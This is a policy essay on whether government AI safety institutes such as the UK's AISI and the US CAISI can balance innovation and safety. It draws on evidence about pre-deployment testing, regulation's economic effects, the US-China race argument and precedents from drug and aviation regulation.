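# Can AI Safety Institutes Reconcile Innovation with Safety?

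## What AI safety institutes are and what is claimed for them

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and about ten other governments have followed. Most of these institutes cannot compel a company to show them a model or forbid it to release one. Supporters believe the institutes still let a country develop AI quickly and keep it safe. Some critics of this view want bodies with legal force, while others want governments to leave AI developers alone.

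AI safety institutes are meant to solve a problem older than AI, which students of technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is part of the economy and hard to change. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter article by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, presented the first institutes as a direct response to this dilemma, because governments would gather evidence about the risks early by testing the models themselves. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding document of the UK institute, gave the institute the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI.

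### From Bletchley Park to the present names

The UK institute grew out of a temporary team. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, and a week later the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent structure. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that only the safety research and testing moved to the new body, while civil servants in the technology department kept the job of finding uses for AI in public services. Different teams were therefore responsible for testing AI and promoting it, though both answered to the same minister.

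The launch took place at an international summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments signed a declaration about risks at the "frontier" of AI. By this they meant mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. The usual definition of a frontier model is also relative to the most capable models at a given time. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 is therefore far behind the frontier now, and the models an institute is meant to study keep changing.

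The United States announced an institute in the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as a first wave with a common design. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre in May 2024, Canada and South Korea opened institutes that November, and France, India and Australia announced theirs in 2025. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK, and an international network links many of them.

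Several of the institutes have changed their names. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, which kept the initials AISI. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. Its name changed again in October 2026, and NIST's page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though it still uses the older initials for one of its model assessments. The centre's work is not limited to machines cleverer than people, since "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

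Published accounts also differ on which UK department houses AISI. Until July 2026 it was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A new prime minister, Andy Burnham, then broke up that department, and the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector. The AI Security Institute's page on the government website confirms the move. The institute's own site still named the old department in October, which probably explains much of the confusion.

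### What the institutes do

Araujo and colleagues found that the UK, US and Japanese institutes are all government bodies with technical staff, a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their work covers research, help with standards, and cooperation with companies and other governments, and nearly all of it relates to evaluations.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests or taking harmful actions, such as training it to refuse questions about making a nerve agent. Araujo and colleagues report that AISI's early evaluations tested whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, and carry out long sequences of actions without a human. Others tested whether users could bypass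 a model's safeguards through prompts, which is known as jailbreaking. Capability and safeguard results need to be interpreted differently, because a model that knows a lot of dangerous chemistry but has strong safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable model with none.

Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer releases the model. If the testers find a serious flaw, the developer can still fix it before release. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported agreements under which Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let CAISI test their models both before and after release. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may also show certain models to the government for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them.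 The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how national security agencies lead this scheme, which includes a classified test of the models' hacking ability.

AI safety institutes vary considerably in their work and budgets. Late in 2024 AISI was the only one of the first three to have published substantial work on concrete evaluations, and Japan's institute had announced that it would do no research and development. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Most of the evidence on whether such institutes work therefore comes from two bodies, and it would be rash to assume that AISI's record is typical of the rest.

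### How an institute differs from its neighbours

Several other kinds of organisation examine AI models or write rules for them. One can distinguish them fairly well by whether they may demand access to a model, publish their findings, or stop a release.

| | May it demand access? | May it publish? | May it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | No, it asks and the developer agrees | Yes, as far as its agreements and its own government allow | No |
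| Regulator | Yes, by law | Usually, within rules on confidentiality | Often, or it can fine the company or order changes |
| Standards body | No | Yes, publishing standards is its main job | No |
| A company's own safety team | It works inside the company and has the access that managers give it | Only what the company approves | Only if managers have given it that authority |
| Private evaluator | No, it works by contract or invitation | As far as the contract allows | No |

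On these questions an institute looks much more like a private evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR or the London firm Apollo Research, than like a regulator. Unlike those evaluators, it is part of the state. Araujo and colleagues argue that this has probably helped institutes negotiate access, since a company that refuses a request may face a law later. They add that a government body may see sensitive information from other agencies that a private tester would not get. Both points are plausible, but both depend on the government of the day. For example, the threat of legislation carries little weight if the government has promised not to legislate.

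State ownership also has a drawback, because an institute can publish only while its government allows it. By August 2026, members of the US Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped making its reports public.

Some bodies fit more than one row of the table. The EU AI Office sits in the international network alongside the institutes and does similar technical work, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act and can demand information from developers and fine them. CAISI is part of a standards agency. ABC News describes how the US car-safety regulator crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then sets national safety standards. AISI can do the equivalent of the crash test but has no authority to set the standard. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action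 when the public testers and the company disagree about whether a model is safe.

### The case for the institutes

Supporters rarely set out their case in full. Spelled out, it needs something like the following premises:

1. Better information about AI models lets a country have both more innovation and more safety.
2. Public bodies can adapt to fast-changing technology.
3. An institute can get access to the models that matter, in time to test them.
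4. Its tests are informative about what the models will do in real use.
5. Its findings change what companies and governments decide.
6. Neither companies nor politicians bend its judgement.
7. It can keep pace as AI develops.

If all of these premises hold, an institute lets a country develop AI fast while keeping it safe. The premises are tested in turn below.

The claim to reconcile innovation with safety rests on premise 1. If it were false, a perfect institute could still tell a country how dangerous a model was, but acting on that information would always reduce innovation. Politicians have asserted the premise from the beginning. The UK government's 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, promised that getting a grip on the risks would let people "maximise the enormous benefits". In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan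 complained that people too often treat innovation and safety as a trade-off, and argued that the country gains from AI only if people trust it enough to use it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee likewise argues that AI will not spread through the economy if the public distrusts it, and says that recent incidents have damaged that trust.

American supporters tend to give a different reason. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, responding to the 2025 renaming in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the idea that innovation and security go hand in hand. But government documents suggest that testing is valuable partly because it takes the place of rules. The White House opens *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order behind the new testing scheme, by refusing to stifle innovation with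 burdensome regulation, and NIST lists guarding American technology against unnecessary regulation by foreign governments among CAISI's tasks.

Both versions of premise 1 could be true without AI becoming any safer. Public trust can rise while the models stay as risky as before, and a government can regulate less whether or not its testers have found anything reassuring. Anyone defending the premise has to show that the information makes AI safer as well as more popular or less regulated.

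Premises 3, 4 and 5 form a chain. An institute cannot test a model without access to it, a bad test misleads its readers, and a good test changes nothing if nobody acts on it. Premises 2 and 7 sound alike but need different evidence. The long record of regulators in fields such as drugs and aircraft shows how well public bodies adapt. Whether an AI safety institute can keep up depends on its staff and money, and on how often companies replace their best models, which is every few months. Regulators might have adapted well in other fields even if the institutes cannot keep up with AI.

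Strengthening some premises on the list can also weaken others. Araujo and colleagues think the first institutes moved quickly because they were small, full of experts and free of the procedures that come with legal powers. AISI's staff describe it similarly, comparing it on AI Security Institute pages to a startup inside government. If that is right, giving an institute the power to demand models or block releases would strengthen premises 3 and 5 but weaken premise 7. It might also weaken premise 6, since a body that can block a valuable product is a bigger target for lobbying. A critic can accept all this and still think the powers are worth having.

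The case depends on all seven premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give the whole set only about a 21% chance (0.8⁷). This figure is rough, because the premises affect one another and can be partly true. An institute with excellent staff will probably find it easier to get access, run good tests and keep up, and an institute might get access to most models but miss a few. Still, the calculation shows why a person can find every step of the case fairly convincing and reasonably doubt the conclusion.

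### Three meanings of "work"

People who disagree about whether the institutes work often have different achievements in mind: producing good research, changing decisions, or reducing harm.

Suppose AISI finds a phrasing that gets a new model to give advice on growing a dangerous virus. If the finding is correct and other testers can repeat it, the research is good. If the developer then repairs the safeguard or delays the release, the finding has changed a decision. It is much harder to tell whether the finding has reduced harm, because the developer's own team might have caught the flaw a week later, or a rival's model might give the same advice to anyone who asks. The reduction in harm depends on the institute's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the institute. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened.

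People who praise the institutes often don't distinguish between these meanings. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI highly effective because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, safety nonprofits around the world use its testing tools, and it has drawn skilled people into government on lower pay than companies offer. These are real achievements, and the vulnerabilities may well have led to repairs, but the list is mostly about research and the capacity to do it. The House of Commons committee calls AISI's work invaluable and then names ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. Both judgments can be right, because research can be excellent in a country where nobody has the authority to act on it.

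## Does safety testing cost innovation?

On the simplest view, safety and innovation trade off at a fixed rate. Each week of testing delays everyone else's use of a model by a week, so a country that wants more safety has to accept less innovation. If this is right, premise 1 of the case for the institutes is false.

Supporters reply that better information eases the trade-off. A government that cannot tell dangerous models from harmless ones has to hold back all of them or allow all of them. If it can tell them apart, it can delay only the dangerous ones and lose less innovation for the same amount of safety. Greater public trust might also help, if a credible test attracts more users than the delay drives away. But neither effect removes the trade-off, because a developer whose model is dangerous still has to fix it or wait.

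Safety testing might delay new models, or it might change what developers work on, for example by moving engineers from new features to safeguards. Counting only releases would show a loss in both cases, even though engineers who build safeguards are also innovating. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) goes further and calls the EU's rules "the very condition of responsible innovation", which leaves no trade-off. That conclusion follows largely from how the paper defines responsible innovation. A patient who waits three months for a useful medical model still goes without its benefits for that time, whether or not the wait made the innovation more responsible.

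### When a test is worth the delay

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a test delays a model's release by t days, and each day of release is worth B to society. The delay then costs B × t. The expected benefit of the test is p × d × a × H, where p is the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d the chance that the test finds it, a the chance that somebody acts on the finding, and H the harm that the flaw would otherwise cause. Testing pays when

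p × d × a × H > B × t

The numbers that follow are invented. Let H be £50 billion, d 0.6, a 1, B £10 million and t 30 days. The delay costs £300 million, and testing a flawed model prevents £30 billion of harm on average. Testing therefore prevents more harm than it costs if the chance of a serious flaw is above 1%. The other rows of the table each change one of these numbers.

| Delay (t) | Chance that someone acts (a) | Harm (H) | Break-even chance of a flaw (p) |
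|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | £50 billion | 1% |
| 90 days | 1 | £50 billion | 3% |
| 30 days | 0.25 | £50 billion | 4% |
| 30 days | 1 | £1 billion | 50% |

If developers ignore three findings out of four, a model has to be four times as likely to be flawed before testing it is worthwhile. An institute whose advice is voluntary can therefore do too little good to justify the delay, even when its tests are good. The harm H probably matters most, because people's estimates of it differ so much, and much of the disagreement over testing is probably about its size. Someone whose worst case is a £1 billion incident would accept a month's delay only if there were at least an even chance of a flaw, while someone who fears a pandemic would accept it for a tiny chance.

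The formula leaves out several things. A test that wrongly flags a sound model delays it needlessly. Repairs cost money and can make a model worse, for instance if a new safeguard also blocks legitimate questions about biology. If a competitor has already released an equally capable model, both sides of the inequality shrink, because the public loses less by waiting for this one and holding it back prevents less harm. Also, d should count only the flaws that the developer would have missed.

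But 30 days may be far too high. Developers run their own checks before a release, and an institute that tests at the same time may cause no delay. With t at zero, testing is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is high enough to justify the testers' own costs, which are small. AISI costs roughly $80 million a year, about a week of the hypothetical daily benefit. The claim that testing need not hinder innovation is therefore much easier to defend for tests that run alongside a developer's own than for tests a developer must wait for.

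### What regulation did to innovation elsewhere

Economists have studied the effect of regulation on innovation for decades, though mostly in industries very different from frontier AI. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that regulation does not consistently suppress or promote innovation. The individual studies are more useful than this overall conclusion because they show what kind of rule hinders innovation.

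Some of the cleanest evidence that regulation can reduce innovation comes from French labour law. A firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and take on several other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tracks the patents of 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms are generally more likely to patent, but the share of firms that patent drops just below the threshold, as one would expect if firms there are reluctant to grow. Because firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the paper also examines how patenting changed when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose for reasons outside its control. Most firms patented more, but the response was much weaker among firms with 45 to 49 employees.

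Aghion and colleagues fit an economic model to these patterns and estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The dip below 50 employees is plain in the data, but the 5.7% figure depends on the model. Only incremental patenting fell, apparently because a small improvement would leave a firm barely over the threshold but facing the full costs of the rules, while a breakthrough would take it well past. Firms also shifted towards labour-saving inventions.

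Little of this applies to testing frontier models. The French rules cost a firm money every year it stays above the threshold, and it can avoid them by staying at 49 employees. Testing adds a cost for each model, and a company can't avoid it by staying small if it wants to remain at the frontier. Thresholds could still cause problems, because if testing applies only above some level of capability, developers have a reason to keep a model just below that level or make it appear to be below it.

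Privacy law seems a closer comparison for AI because it regulates software. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The apps that disappeared had few users, so losing them probably did little harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying because developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, and the number reaching 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of launches. Janßen and colleagues use a model of the market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose about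 32% of the benefit they get from apps.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was purging outdated apps from its store at the time, as it had announced in late 2017. The total fell by 116,654 in a single day more than a month before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law covered equally, kept almost the same number of apps through the middle of 2018. This is a strong objection to blaming GDPR for the exits. It is a weaker objection to the finding about new apps, because Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. But launches began falling on both stores before the law applied, perhaps because developers were anticipating it or because the market was maturing. GDPR covers any app with European users, so there were few unaffected apps for comparison.

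Even if GDPR caused the whole fall in launches, it imposed a fixed cost on a vast number of small developers, many of whom earned almost nothing from an app. AI safety institutes test models from a handful of companies, for which testing costs a trivial amount compared with training. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen describe a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to the EU market lost about 8% of their profits after GDPR. Small technology firms lost more, while large IT service providers showed no significant decline. Frontier developers look much more like the large providers. The point about unpredictability still applies, because if testing ever discouraged a newcomer from training a frontier model, nobody would know what that company might have built.

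In 1995 the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that regulation can spur innovation. They said that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can partly or fully cover the cost of complying. Later economists split their argument into a weak version, in which regulation leads to some innovation, and a strong version, in which firms end up better off overall. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (2024), a statistical synthesis of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation and that flexible rules can foster it. The OECD nevertheless calls the evidence inconclusive, with results that vary between studies of countries, industries and single firms.

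These conclusions are compatible, because environmental rules demand green innovation, and a firm that files more patents on cleaner engines may file fewer on something else. For AI, the weak version would predict more invention in safeguards and testing methods. That would be useful, but it is no reason to expect better models sooner. An institute also exerts less pressure than an environmental regulator. A firm has to comply with a pollution limit, though it can choose how, whereas a developer can choose to do nothing if the institute has no legal powers.

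Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen find more consistent evidence that uncertainty discourages investment across many industries. In medical technology, for example, the first device of a new kind spends about a third longer in US approval than later ones, and the gap shrinks when the regulator publishes objective guidance. An institute could reduce uncertainty for AI developers by publishing its tests well in advance. The US scheme of June 2026 may increase uncertainty, because the models it covers are chosen through a classified process. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that this gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice.

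### AI rules and investment

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, searched 4.7 million European patent applications for signs that the EU's AI Act, proposed in April 2021 and adopted in 2024, had driven innovation away. EU applications in core AI techniques were 97.9% higher in 2021 than their 2016 to 2020 average, a larger rise than the United States' 78.6% but smaller than the 102.3% for the rest of the world. They conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation. But the comparison includes no year after 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The figures are decent evidence that the proposal did not deter European inventors, but they don't measure the effect of the law itself.

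The same study also reports that European patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6% after GDPR, about half the American rate. But among patents with applicants or inventors from more than one country, which tend to be more valuable, growth was 70.9% in Europe and 44.2% in the United States. These results are consistent with the app study because the privacy patents cover cryptography and computer security. A privacy law creates demand for both, so patents in these fields can grow while app makers struggle.

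Tomić and Dragičević also ask why the EU spends a smaller share of its income on research than the United States does. They estimate that regulation accounts for about 2% of the gap, far less than fragmented capital markets, the mix of industries or public research funding. This is evidence against the claim that red tape explains Europe's lag, but it is less useful for AI because their measure is a general index of product-market regulation that doesn't cover safety testing.

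Europe looks weaker on venture capital than on patents. Hennings and Schiereck (2026, *Limited capital?*) examined about 8,000 venture-capital rounds for AI companies. Europe kept pace with the United States in the number of deals but not in their size, and since late 2024 AI has received about 60% of venture capital in the United States, compared with 31% in Europe. They attribute the difference to America's deeper markets for risky investments and do not try to isolate the effect of any law. They date the start of the AI investment boom to the second quarter of 2021, when the EU proposed the AI Act, so timing alone cannot rule out some effect of the proposal.

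The effect may be modest. Europe's shortage of venture capital is older than the Act. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture investment over the past decade at 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. More than 70% of the fund managers in a European Investment Fund survey (EIF, 2026) invest in AI, and most regard funding as broadly available. Their answers may understate the shortage, since fund managers are not the ones who go without funding.

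Small firms report costs from regulation. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (2025) described a survey of European developers at small technology companies. A third had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had not. A trade group, the App Association, estimates that the rules cost each small technology firm an average of $109,000 to $375,000 a year. The group has an interest in a high figure, and its members are not training frontier models, but that cost could put a young company out of business.

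Nobody can yet measure how the heaviest part of the AI Act, its requirements for high-risk systems, affects innovation. The Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the EU has postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028, as *Rethinking Health Care Regulatory Sandboxes Under the European Union AI Act* (2026) explains. It is therefore too early to blame those requirements for Europe's position in AI or to call them harmless.

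Theory doesn't settle the matter either, because even when companies underprovide safety, whether a rule helps can depend on how strict it is and which companies it covers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a simplified market in which one company provides a general AI model, other firms build products on it, and each chooses how much to spend on safety. Without regulation, they do not choose the amounts that would be best for the industry as a whole. A minimum safety standard for the finished products never reduces their spending on safety, but it can raise or lower profits and welfare. If the standard applies to the provider instead, the other firms respond by spending less on safety, and a very strict standard may drive the provider out of the market.

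### The argument from international competition

The US administration has a different objection, which the break-even calculation leaves out because it covers only the benefits of a single model. The administration argues, roughly, that the United States has a short lead in a race with China, and that the winner will take most of the rewards. In its view, burdensome rules would slow American developers and China would not slow down to match, so the United States should avoid such rules, and winning will itself help with the risks.

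The administration sees AI development as a race. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* website says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. In September 2026 a reporter asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down, as several of its leaders had just urged. Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). It is less clear what winning means. If it means being first to some decisive capability, a few months could matter enormously. If it means having the largest ecosystem, the winner is the country whose AI the most people and governments choose to use, and a country could lose by having an accident that frightens them away.

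Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, estimated the US lead over China at six to nine months. A 30-day wait is between a ninth and a sixth of that lead, and a 90-day wait is between a third and a half. The administration seems to have reasoned along these lines, since Trump refused to sign an order with a 90-day period for early government access and signed one with 30 days. But the order concerns the release of a finished model. While the government examines that model, the developer can keep training the next one and use the finished model to help. The wait delays sales and adoption, but it need not shorten the lead in what American companies can build by a month.

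The White House order complains of burdensome regulation. Economic evidence on small firms and fixed costs gives this complaint some support, but evidence on very large firms gives it much less. The administration evidently does not consider voluntary testing burdensome, since the same order set up a scheme for it.

The premise about China is hard to check. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position. *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap as reliance on tech firms* (IANS, 2026) reported that by November the administration had opened a dialogue with China and reached a voluntary safety accord with major technology companies. This suggests that the two countries have something to discuss, which would not be true in a pure race. It doesn't prove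 that Chinese developers would accept delays, since a government can easily express concern without acting on it.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that winning the AI race takes care of the risks. Winning may keep a hostile government from getting the most powerful systems first, but it doesn't fix a flaw in an American model, which is just as dangerous when the United States is ahead.

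Critics of the race argument add that accidents and lost trust also slow adoption. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites game-theoretic work on the United States, the EU, the UK, Russia and China. In that work, minimal regulation never gives consumers the best outcome, and strict regulation becomes the best choice when foreign competition is strong. This is the opposite of the administration's conclusion, though such results depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions about consumers and rivals.

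There is little direct evidence about trust. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) describes AI as a major issue in the American election year, with concern in both parties, but much of that concern is about the data centers that companies are building in small towns, which testing models will not make more welcome. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen review research on privacy law that links some rules to gains in consumer trust, but only small ones. To show that testing speeds up adoption, an institute's supporters would need evidence that hospitals, banks and other buyers know about its tests and use more AI because of them.

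## How earlier regulators adapted to new technology

Premise 2 of the case for AI safety institutes is that public bodies can adapt to fast-changing technology. The institutes are too new for their own record to show whether this is true. But governments have regulated drugs, aircraft, finance and fertility treatment through decades of technical change, and researchers have measured the results in several cases.

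### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he recalled an early royal commission on the motor car, which thought the car's worst effect was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could have shaped the car's future fairly easily, but they didn't know what to prevent. By the time people understood smog, they had built their suburbs and jobs around driving.

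*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) traces the dilemma to three assumptions, about time, knowledge and power. An AI safety institute addresses only the assumption about knowledge, because its tests don't give the government new power to act on the results.

Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* notes that a young technology's likely consequences may be known only to those closely involved in developing it. A government can gain some of this knowledge by hiring or consulting them, but it is harder to learn things that nobody knows yet. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies and policies that they could easily correct if they proved mistaken. *Social Control of Technological Risks* treats the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than his version of it, and points to other scholars who emphasise uncertainty more than timing. If they are right,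 a government that waits may still not learn enough.

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. It often appears alongside Collingridge's dilemma, but a government could solve one without the other. For example, a regulator might rewrite its rules every month and still not know what to put in them. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), an essay by a critic of early regulation, lists three causes of the pacing problem: inventions combine to produce more inventions, the public quickly gets used to new tools and expects better ones, and governments have become worse at adapting. Only the last cause is about government, and it contradicts premise 2.

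### Regulation designed for revision

Adaptive regulation is designed in advance to be revised as evidence arrives. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) sets two conditions for it. The government must commit beforehand to re-examining a policy from scratch, and it must systematically try to gather new facts for that re-examination.

McCray and colleagues then looked for examples in the United States and found 32 candidates, including orders from several presidents that agencies should review their old rules. They excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because the programmes had changed nothing substantial. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, while others only gathered evidence. The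 highway safety agency, for example, published studies on how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used them to adjust a rule. An AI safety institute would have the same problem if nobody acted on its findings.

Five programmes met both conditions, covering air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years, and independent scientists check the evidence before the agency's policy staff decide what to change. The standard for airborne particles at first covered all visible smoke. Research then showed that smaller particles do more harm, so the agency switched to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite very uncertain figures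 in which particle rules account for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all US regulation. The agency still missed many of its five-year deadlines and began several reviews only after opponents took it to court.

McCray and colleagues noticed that the planned adaptation they found had been imposed by outsiders. Agencies have understandable reasons to resist it. Enforcing a rule that may soon change seems unfair, reversals look weak, and most of the budget for analysis goes to new rules. In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rules. The National Transportation Safety Board, for instance, investigates air crashes but cannot change aircraft rules. Congress made it independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on DC-10s and critics accused the aviation regulator of resisting the board's recommendations. The board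 has since issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80% of them.

The board's record is probably the best precedent the institutes' supporters have, because the board changes a great deal through recommendations alone. But many of its recommendations go to regulators that can ground an aircraft or rewrite a safety standard, and AISI has no such regulator to send its findings to.

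The survey shows that planned adaptation is possible but rare. It offers little evidence on whether adaptive programmes do better than ordinary ones, because McCray and colleagues did not compare outcomes. Interest has grown since then. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a conference that considered planned adaptation for driverless cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

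### Faster drug reviews

Researchers have studied drug approval more closely than most kinds of regulation, so it offers some of the best evidence on what happens when a regulator speeds up. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) complained mainly that it took too long to approve drugs. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies pay fees and the FDA in return accepts deadlines for its decisions. The deadline is six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others. Congress has to reconsider the arrangement every five years, because the act expires unless it is renewed.

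Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales and review times to estimate the value of earlier approvals under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. They estimated that drug makers gained $7 billion to $11 billion and consumers gained $7 billion to $20 billion. They converted the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by valuing each year at $100,000. Because the total includes drug makers' gains, this figure is not an estimate of how much longer patients lived. They also estimated that drugs approved under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They call this an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the act and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

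The true harm could still be higher, because their figures rely on side effects that patients, doctors and companies report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. The biggest doubt concerns Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and several colleagues used the records of a Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of those patients died and each lost about 16 years of life, even the lower figure implies more than 600,000 lost life years, about twice the largest estimate of the act's benefits.

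Another FDA official objected that the estimate of these deaths came from a mathematical model full of assumptions, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without a deadline. So it would be wrong to subtract the whole loss from the act's benefits. But a regulator can make good decisions for years and still do net harm through one bad approval of a widely used product.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether the deadlines themselves led to worse decisions. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received its most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying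 a few could change the result considerably.

Further studies haven't ended the dispute. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) found the same pattern over a longer period and with more measures of harm. It suggests that deadlines cut short the final discussions, when the FDA decides how to label a drug and manage its risks. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied that the data still contained errors and left out other differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, it found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Those corrections may be right, but Nardinelli is an FDA economist and was defending his own agency.

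Evidence from other countries makes explanations based on this one law less likely. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) reports that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. According to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), about 20% of approvals come in the December surges. Drugs approved in these busy periods have significantly more harmful effects, including deaths. Time pressure therefore probably makes reviews worse, whether or not a law creates it. Reviewers might also leave the most difficult drugs until last, which would produce some of the same pattern. Either way, the pattern is a reason for caution about the 30-day limit in the US scheme for AI models.

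A regulator can also save time by getting involved earlier. In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation, under which senior FDA staff advise companies throughout the development of promising drugs for serious conditions. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) summarises a study in which the designation shortened late-stage development by 23%. The drugs were as safe after approval as similar drugs approved through the ordinary process, and less experienced firms saved the most time in the final stage. An AI safety institute that advises developers during training might help similarly, but companies take the FDA's advice seriously partly because it later decides whether to approve their drugs.

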